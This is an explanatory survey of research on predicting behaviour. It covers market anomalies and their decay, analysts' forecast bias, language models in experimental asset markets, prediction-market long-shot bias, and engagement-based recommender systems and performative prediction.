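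*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that many professional traders invest other people's money. When a mispricing grows, traders betting against it lose money, and their clients may withdraw funds just when the bet is most attractive. Traders who know this will bet less in the first place.

A rational investor might buy an overpriced share, hoping to sell it before the price falls. To decide, the investor needs to estimate what the share is worth and forecast how long others will keep paying more than that.

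### Anomalies before and after publication

Researchers have found many patterns in share returns, called anomalies, that standard models of risk do not explain. For example, companies that expand their assets quickly have tended to give shareholders lower returns afterwards. If investors' predictable mistakes cause such a pattern, a forecaster who understands them can profit, but so can everyone else who reads the research.

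McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. The average return from trading on them was 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that made 1% a month in the original data would have made 0.74% a month, then 0.42%.

McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall as an upper limit on the effect of luck and selective reporting, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the research. Returns were higher for predictors that relied on volatile or thinly traded shares, as one would expect if such shares are harder to arbitrage.

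Later researchers disagree about how many anomalies were real to begin with. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, limited the influence of very small companies and found that 65% of 452 anomalies failed a standard test of statistical significance. But Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, found that most of the patterns they tested held up, including in new data from 93 countries.

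In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Jacobs and Müller studied 39 national markets and found that anomaly returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Arbitrage may be easier there. But most researchers also looked for anomalies in American data, so luck would have inflated the original American results the most.

Some anomalies may not involve mistakes. If certain shares do badly in recessions, when people most need the money, investors will hold them only for a higher average return. The extra return compensates them for a risk that the standard model leaves out, and publishing a paper about it should not make it disappear. The fall in returns after publication is therefore evidence that mistakes caused part of the original returns. What remains could reflect risk, trading costs or slow learning. Researchers need a model of risk to call a return abnormal, just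 as they need a normative model to call a choice biased.

Decay also makes it easy to overstate what an AI trader would have earned. *Real Time ML* (2024) notes that tests of machine-learning strategies often include anomalies from the start of the data, although researchers discovered most of them years or decades later. Investors probably didn't single out asset growth, for example, before research on it appeared in the mid-2000s. Strategies limited to what investors could have known at the time earn less, though they still make money.

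Transaction costs reduce the profit further. According to *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, an influential test of 94 predictors ignored these costs, even though one of its neural-network strategies had an average turnover of more than 100% a month.

### Measuring analysts' errors by machine

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and on average these are too high. To find out which forecasts are too high before the companies report, one needs a better forecast to compare them with. van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, made one with a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used company accounts, share prices, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts. The measure of bias is

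bias = (analysts' forecast − machine forecast) / share price

The table shows average earnings per share in dollars, from 1986 to 2019.

| Forecast horizon | Analysts | Machine | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Two years | 1.77 | 1.38 | 1.39 |

The machine's average forecast was close to the truth, but its forecasts for individual companies were only slightly better than the analysts', with an average squared error 2% lower at one year and 6% lower at two. The analysts' forecasts were also among its most useful inputs, so it was mostly correcting their judgment rather than replacing it.

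This design needs both kinds of model. The machine forecast represents what a well-informed person should have expected, and the analysts' forecast represents what people did expect. If investors believe the analysts, shares with the most inflated forecasts should earn lower returns. Van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted shares into five groups by how far the analysts' forecast exceeded the machine's. The lowest group returned 1.32% a month, and the highest lost 0.14%. Companies with inflated forecasts also issued more shares, perhaps because their managers knew that investors were too optimistic.

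*Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) showed that the trading profit was an error caused by look-ahead bias, because the test used information investors did not have at the time. The strategy had appeared to earn 1.54% a month beyond what standard risk factors explain, but removing the bias erased this return. Other machine-learning methods did not restore it, and simple linear models forecast earnings just as accurately. The original researchers posted a corrigendum in January 2025.

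Analysts' forecasts are optimistic compared with actual earnings, as well as with the machine's forecasts. But investors may not share that optimism. *Expectations Matter* found that share prices largely corrected for analysts' predictable errors, and that the rest of the correction took up to nine months. A forecaster who assumes that investors believe whatever analysts say will therefore expect much larger profits than the market offers. The paper also found that 80% of the machine forecasts it evaluated did not beat the analysts. The most accurate one beat them consistently, by correcting errors that could be predicted from information such as the analysts' past mistakes.

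Better evidence that investors make predictable mistakes comes from a test designed to avoid hindsight. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a model that was trained on data from 1970 to 2005 and then made forecasts through 2023 using only information available at each date. The model's forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's, and its forecasts of share returns were better than those of individual investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters.

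A strategy that held shares only when the model predicted they would beat Treasury bills earned 4.6% a year more than a standard risk model would predict. Most of the gains came in turbulent periods, so they depend on a few episodes such as the 2008 crisis.

A machine benchmark can also have errors that look like human ones. Developers use regularization to stop an algorithm from fitting noise, usually by penalizing complicated or extreme solutions. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) shows that a rational forecaster who regularizes optimally will still fail the usual tests for bias. The paper's machine forecasts had almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead. Analysts with technical training also shifted sharply towards overreaction after 2013, around the time that machine learning spread. Overreaction can therefore come from a sensible way of handling noisy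 data, and a person whose forecast differs from a machine's is not necessarily wrong.

### Language models as traders

If AI systems do more of the trading, a price forecaster will need to know how they behave, as well as how people do. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a classic experiment on bubbles. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest a period, and at the end the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, so a share's fundamental value is 0.7/0.05, or 14, in every period.

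Each market had 20 copies of one model and ran for 30 periods. Prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets stayed within about a unit of 14. The Grok-2 market had a bubble and a crash, while prices in the GPT-3.5 market rose steadily. Prices in both of those markets were still far closer to 14 than prices in 19 markets of human traders. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are a poor substitute for people in such experiments.

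Ouyang and Sui (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dissecting AI Trading*, where 14 models played the same basic game for 20 periods. On average across the models, the price rose above 14 and then fell back, as it does with people. The table shows some results from both experiments. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between the price and 14.

| Traders | Experiment | Typical gap |
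|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| People (average price) | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |

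The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The experiments used mostly different models, and results vary greatly by model. Llama 3.1 produced the largest bubbles, while its successor, Llama 3.3, priced the share almost perfectly. The researchers also judged the bubbles against different benchmarks. A typical gap of 10.7 between price and value is a severe bubble relative to a value of 14, but it is only about half the gap in the human markets.

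Ouyang and Sui also looked for human biases in individual decisions. The models expected recent price changes to continue. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, their forecast of the return over the next ten periods was about 6 points higher, although the share's fundamental value never changed. The models also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged particular biases and larger when prompts encouraged them, so their size depended on the traders' instructions as well as the model.

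The evidence is less convincing for the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The models were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid. But the analysis treats the original shares as bought for 14, so a trader who has bought no others shows a gain exactly when the shares are overpriced and there is good reason to sell. Ouyang and Sui adjusted for the models' price forecasts, but this may not fully separate a bias from a sensible response to a high price.

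Language models may still have learned something about how investors judge gains and losses. Someone who buys a share at $300 and watches it rise to $400 and then fall to $350 can think of this as a $50 gain or a $50 loss. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues let a small Llama model decide whether some traders in a simulated market would buy or sell, while fixed rules set their prices. With these traders, the market reproduced a known anomaly in which returns tend to be lower after a price has been near its all-time high. Traders that followed only conventional rules did not reproduce it.

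### Trading with trend-followers

Most of these experiments filled a market with copies of one model. Saxena and colleagues used the Hommes market to test what happens when the mix of participants changes. They began with 15 models, each playing with five copies of itself. Five of the models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their copies made biased forecasts.

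More capable models did not always produce more rational prices. The weakest models did not extend trends aggressively enough to start a bubble, and the strongest calculated the fundamental value. Those in between could follow a trend but did not work out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B, for example, formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering but not when the researchers switched its reasoning off. Its markets resembled human markets more than any rational-expectations solution did, though its bubbles formed faster and took longer to deflate than human ones.

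The researchers then placed one copy of a stronger model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 at first, earned little, and switched to following the trend.

| Sixth trader | Its average points | Average for the other five | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
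| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash's written explanations show that, like the sixth person in the worked example, it predicted the other traders' forecasts and based its own on them. It earned more than they did, and bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with fundamental value for longer, which slowed the bubbles down but lowered its score. Neither model came close to the 1,300 points a perfect forecaster would earn each period, so although both responded sensibly to the other traders, neither fully predicted what those traders would do.

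Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the formula that sets the price, which was not in the prompt and must have come from its training. It could also identify the original experiment from the instructions. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that it could work out the other traders' behaviour in an unfamiliar market.

A forecaster cannot predict the price in a mixed market by averaging how each model behaves in a single-model market. When six different models traded together, about half of 50 runs produced a bubble, some after a long calm, although only two of the models had formed bubbles in single-model markets. One of Henning and colleagues' three mixed markets also had a bubble, while prices in the other two stayed near 14.

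The rules of the two games help explain why models with a correct estimate of an asset's value might act on it in one game but not the other. In the trading game, anyone who holds a share to the end receives 14 for it, so buying below 14 and selling above it is a reasonable plan whatever the other traders believe. Traders in the Hommes market earn points only for predicting the price, so a correct estimate of value helps them only if the others share it.

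But a guaranteed final payment does not always prevent a bubble. Ouyang and Sui banned short selling, so traders that valued the asset below its market price could only sell the shares they already owned. In some of their mixed markets, bubble-prone models pulled the price as far from 14 as they did when they traded only with each other. Limits to arbitrage can therefore matter even when some traders price the asset correctly.

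### Long shots in prediction markets

Prediction markets also have a final payment. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so people often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. A trader who plans to sell early must guess what others will pay, but one who waits for the result only needs an estimate of the probability that is more accurate than the price.

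Prices in betting markets often depart from true probabilities in a predictable direction. Bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. In *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010), Snowberg and Wolfers found that bets on American racehorses with odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting on every favourite lost about 5.5%. They conclude that people misjudge small probabilities, as prospect theory suggests, and do not simply enjoy risk.

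*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) reports a similar pattern on Kalshi, an American prediction market. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average.

Profiting from this bias is harder than one would expect from those losses. Suppose contracts that cost 5 cents pay out 2% of the time, so buyers lose 60% on average. A trader who takes the other side pays 95 cents for a 98% chance of $1, and gains 3 cents on average, or 3.2%. A fee of 1 cent cuts that to 2.1%. If the result is a year away, a savings account might pay more. The trader also has to know the true probability precisely, because if these contracts pay out 5% of the time, the trader makes no profit even without a fee.

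Good scores in forecasting contests are weak evidence that an AI system can correct the market's error on long shots. If an event's true probability is 2%, forecasting 2% instead of 5% improves the expected Brier score by only (0.05 − 0.02)², or 0.0009. A system can therefore score almost as well as possible while repeating the market's error, and one that relies on market prices may well do so.

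Some AI forecasters appear able to beat market prices. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market. The model's bets returned more than 10% in simulated trading on Polymarket, another prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports promising returns for language models, but finds that they were slower than markets to take in new information as an event approached. Neither paper shows that the profit came from exploiting the favourite-longshot bias rather than from better information about particular events.

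Simulated bets on past events carry the same risk of hindsight as the analyst strategy, because a language model may have read about the outcome in training. *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the paper *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, reports that a model's forecasts of share returns had noticeably more predictive power when the model was more likely to have seen the news item before. That relationship was no longer significant for news that appeared after the model's training data ended, though the forecasts still predicted returns.

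Live bets avoid this problem, and comparing a system's profits on cheap and expensive contracts would show whether it was exploiting the bias. If many systems exploited it, their trades would push the price of long shots down towards the true probability, and the profit would shrink as it did for published anomalies.

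## Recommender systems, which shape the behaviour they predict

A trader who predicts other people's mistakes moves the price a little. A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or songs a person sees next, has much more influence on what it predicts, because people rarely click on things it doesn't show them. Most of these systems rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicking, liking and watching. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

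These predictions can be accurate and still serve people badly. Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may be right to predict that the guest would finish a second bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host puts the chips somewhere else.

### One user with two selves

The chips example comes from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), which models a user as an impulsive self and a reflective self. The paper assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misunderstanding users, not from putting profit first.

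The user views one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **Value (v):** what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **Outside option (W):** what the reflective self would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- **Span (q):** the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p):** the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.

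At first the reflective self gains v − W from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then it has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the two phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

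The reflective self can foresee all this, and it avoids the platform if the net value would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
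| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The platform would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes engagement gives the user zero net value.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If p stays at 0 and the span rises from 0.8 to 0.89, the user again views nine items instead of five, but the net value rises from 10 to 18. In the table's case, nine items are worth only 6, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

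Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The net value then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is 0.55, then falls. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.94, when the user views almost 20 items for no net gain. In this case, the platform would serve the user best with somewhat moreish content.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, or it may have a longer span but less value, such as a long series of instructional videos that teaches what one short video could. The second problem can arise even for users with no impulsive self. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value.

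Surveys can help a platform find out which situation it is in. If users say they want to view five items but view nine, the four extra items equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. The platform could then test a remedy such as reminders to take a break. Suppose one item in ten becomes a reminder that has no value, hooks nobody and leaves the user's interest unchanged. When p is 0.9, the average session falls from 14 items to about 10, and the net value rises from 1 to about 5. When p is 0, the reminders reduce the net value from 10 to 9.4.

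The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants and assumes that this self can accurately judge whether a visit is worthwhile. Separately, it may be impossible to identify these preferences from behaviour alone.

### Clicks that hide how much people care

Users can also lose out when they always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items on each visit. The user picks the better one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and −1 to the rest. For example, if 1% of users love niche items, those items are worth 99 to them, so the average across all users is zero.

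When few enough people love niche items, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing those items. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item, then drops niche items for users whose choices suggest they don't love them. If the platform values each visit 1% less than the one before, this second policy lowers engagement by only 0.12% and raises users' total value by 53%. If the platform values only the current visit, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' value by 29%.

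The gain is so large because a click counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 99 to the user. Even a perfect forecast of clicks would miss the difference. The exact figures depend on the assumption that a few people love niche items enormously, but the platform can do better without measuring anyone's enjoyment, just by offering some variety and seeing what people choose.

### What it costs to train a feed

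Users who understand how a feed works can try to change what it shows them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient they need to be. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the person listening for longer, so a system that maximizes listening time recommends them. By refusing them, the listener shows the system that they want something else, but misses songs they would have enjoyed.

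Suppose calm music is worth 10 and the singer's songs are worth 8, and the listener values each recommendation at γ times the one before. Always accepting the singer's songs is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing the first one and getting calm music from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), which is more only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or roughly how many recommendations ahead the person looks. Refusing pays only if

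horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer's songs)

which is 10/(10 − 8), or 5. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10. People who don't look that far ahead give in, and the system keeps recommending what holds their attention. This threshold applies when enough other listeners really do want the singer. If most listeners want calm music, the system has less reason to recommend anything else.

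A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. If the singer's songs hold the listener for twice as long as calm music and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot whose provider charges for each call and so earns more from long conversations. However, Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system has correct information about how each type of user behaves. In practice, both would have to learn this.

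### A feedback loop with fixed tastes

A recommender creates a feedback loop when its predictions change the behaviour it later learns from. In an invented example, people click on one item 60% of the time when they see it, and on another 40% of the time. The system starts by showing both equally often, then shows each in proportion to its share of the latest clicks.

| Round | First item's share of exposure | First item's share of clicks |
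|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 88% |
| 6 | 88% | 92% |

Each reset multiplies the ratio of the first item's exposure to the second's by 60/40, or 1.5. Someone who looked only at total clicks would conclude that the first item had become far more popular, although tastes never changed. Dividing each item's clicks by the number of times people saw it would correct the mistake, because the resulting click rates would still be 60% and 40%.

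The loop also makes the system look more successful, because the overall click rate rises from 50% to about 58%. But if 60% of users like only the first item and the other 40% like only the second, then by round 6 the second group sees something it likes 12% of the time, down from 50%.

Exposure can also change tastes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that behaviour can create new preferences as well as being shaped by existing ones. Suppose that in each round after the first, familiarity raises the first item's click rate by 2 percentage points and neglect lowers the second's by 2. The first item's share of exposure then goes 50%, 60%, 71%, 81%, 89%, 95%. Dividing clicks by exposure no longer gives the original tastes. In round 5 it gives 68% and 32%, which correctly describes people's tastes by then but doesn't show how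 much the system changed them. To measure that, the platform would need a comparison group whose recommendations did not depend on earlier clicks.

The change in tastes also makes people easier to predict. With a click rate of 60%, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. At 68%, it is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. The system's score can therefore improve even if the model does not. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, warn that it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users or changed their behaviour to suit its objective. They also argue that preventing all such change would be wrong, because people sometimes want their tastes to change. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Deliberate attempts to change people's choices also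 raise questions about consent.

### Forecasts that survive publication

Economists worried about forecasts that change behaviour long before recommender systems existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a platform predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. Others are self-defeating, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to it and congest it.

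In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct after people react to it. A formula from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) makes this easy to see. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast, but a confident forecast makes supporters less likely to vote. If the published forecast is f, the chance of winning becomes

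0.5 × w + 0.9 × (1 − w), where w = 4(f − 0.5)²

Publishing a forecast of 90% reduces the chance to 64%. Publishing 64% instead would raise it to 87%, so both forecasts would be wrong. A forecast of 78% would be accurate, because publishing it makes the chance 78%.

A forecast that remains accurate after it is published must exist if people's reactions change smoothly as the forecast changes. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so somewhere between them the forecast must equal the resulting probability. If reactions change suddenly at some point, there may be no such forecast. For example, every published forecast would be wrong if a candidate had a 90% chance of winning after any forecast up to 70%, but only a 40% chance after a higher one.

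A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by choosing between forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can learn to make random forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people react. In the example above, if a forecaster published 70% three-fifths of the time and 71% otherwise, the candidate would win 70% of the time, very close to the average forecast of 70.4%. This average accuracy is less useful to anyone who reads only one of the forecasts.

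### A stable model and the best one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies often deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on recent data. In symbols, the rule is

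θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for the data, and D(θₜ) for the behaviour that occurs while the current model is in use. The new model is therefore the one that would have best predicted people's behaviour under the old model. A stable model predicts the behaviour it causes at least as well as any other model would, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The best model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the behaviour it causes, and it may not be stable.

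One of their examples, adapted here to a recommender with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose 60% of sports fans would click on a video if the system forecast a 50% click rate. The system displays the video more prominently when its forecast is higher, so each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the click rate by 0.3 points. Repeated retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 60%, 63% and 63.9%, and it settles at 64.3%.

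| Forecast | Fans who click | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% (best) | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The forecast with the best score is 7.5 points too high. It scores best because it makes the fans' behaviour more predictable. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Neither model includes whether the fans are glad they watched.

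Retraining would never lead to the 75% forecast, because on data collected while the stable model is in use, that forecast would score 0.241, worse than the stable model's 0.230. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data such a model produces contradicts it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if behaviour is not too sensitive to the model and the loss rises steeply enough as the model moves away from its best setting. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the two can be far apart. In an extreme case where people act with exactly the probability the system forecasts, every forecast is correct, so retraining would not change it. Yet a forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while a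 forecast of 100% has a perfect score of 0.

There is a safety argument for accepting the worse score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers a procedure that chooses a forecast while treating the outcome as fixed, then repeats this until the forecast and outcome match. The final forecast is honest, and the system doesn't choose between self-fulfilling forecasts to serve a goal. But the forecast it reaches depends on details such as its starting point, so the outcome could still be bad for people.

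Sometimes a forecast should turn out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the purpose of predicting an illness may be to prevent it. If people judged a system only by its accuracy, they would give it no credit for a warning that prevented an illness.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

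The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the engagement ranking angrier than about 68% of tweets in the newest-first feed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
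| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, so the audit is not evidence that it fails people in general. The clearest problem is with political tweets, which were angrier and less wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, how people spent their time conflicted with what they said they wanted.

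Twitter's ranking also appears to have favoured tweets that attracted engagement, as in the feedback loop. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that the ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. But the audit counted likes weeks after the tweets were posted, so some may have had no likes because few people saw them.

None of this shows that the ranking changed people's views permanently. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. They cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which Guess and colleagues measured hostility between political groups two weeks to three months after the experiment began and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms. That experiment could not detect a slower effect in which the ranking changes what people post, and so changes everyone's feed.

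The once common fear that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme political videos also looks exaggerated. Milli and colleagues note that later research found viewers often reached these videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. A correlation between using a platform and seeing extreme content can therefore arise because people went there looking for it.

### Rushed choices and biased rankings

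If impulsive choices are the problem, systems trained on quick decisions should serve people worse than systems trained on careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with people's tendency to favour members of their own group. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose between films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested they were from the participant's own group or a different one. Participants favoured their own group more when they had to rush, and an algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unrushed choices.

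Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. Posts by own-race friends in the bottom quarter of users' stated preferences ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up. The researchers found a similar bias between Hindus and Muslims in India, but detected no bias in People You May Know in either country.

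The laboratory result is stronger evidence about the cause because participants were randomly assigned to rush or not, whereas the Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose. People may also hide prejudice when asked which posts they want to see, which would make the ranking look more biased than they are. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the research was about discrimination, and that hiding prejudice should also have affected the results for People You May Know.

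Ranking can also turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose people click on 51% of posts from their own group and 50% of otherwise identical posts from another group. This difference is barely noticeable, but a system that ranked posts strictly by expected clicks would put every post from their own group first. Since people usually start at the top, they would then see and click on fewer posts from the other group.

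### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they picked the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 already collected. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

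Careful choice therefore doesn't remove every bias. In Agan and colleagues' audit, people's stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking did, but in this simulation they favoured their own political side more than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to pick the less hostile tweets when a person wanted several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. However, the simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could do with thousands.

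*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found an even wider gap between what people choose deliberately and what maximizes engagement. Young adults in the experiment arranged their own news feeds, which resembled the engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. At least near the top of the feed, predicted engagement was therefore a worse guide than chance to what participants chose. Their feeds exposed them to about as much news from across the political divide as the engagement feed did, which is some evidence against the fear that people would build echo chambers if left to choose. But participants said they wanted diverse political views, and their own choices did not give them more than the engagement feed did.

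Other researchers have asked people about broad values instead of individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered 141 people's Twitter feeds by the values each person considered important. Participants saw the result next to Twitter's engagement ranking and judged which feed better reflected a given value. This tests whether people can recognize their values in a feed, not whether the feed is better for them.

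A good job recommendation depends on both what the job seeker likes and whether they are likely to be hired. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two randomized field experiments on such recommendations. The first compared recommendations based on the chance of being hired, on the job seeker's preferences, and on both. After seeing the results, the researchers gave preferences a more direct role but kept predicting hiring as the main objective. Serving job seekers well therefore depends partly on accurately predicting what employers will do.

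Stated preferences can mislead too. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that people often cannot explain their own preferences, and advise against entirely replacing behavioural data with survey answers. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then watch lowbrow ones. The list may reflect what they value, or only what they would like to value when less tired. The wording of a question can also change the answer, and platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks.

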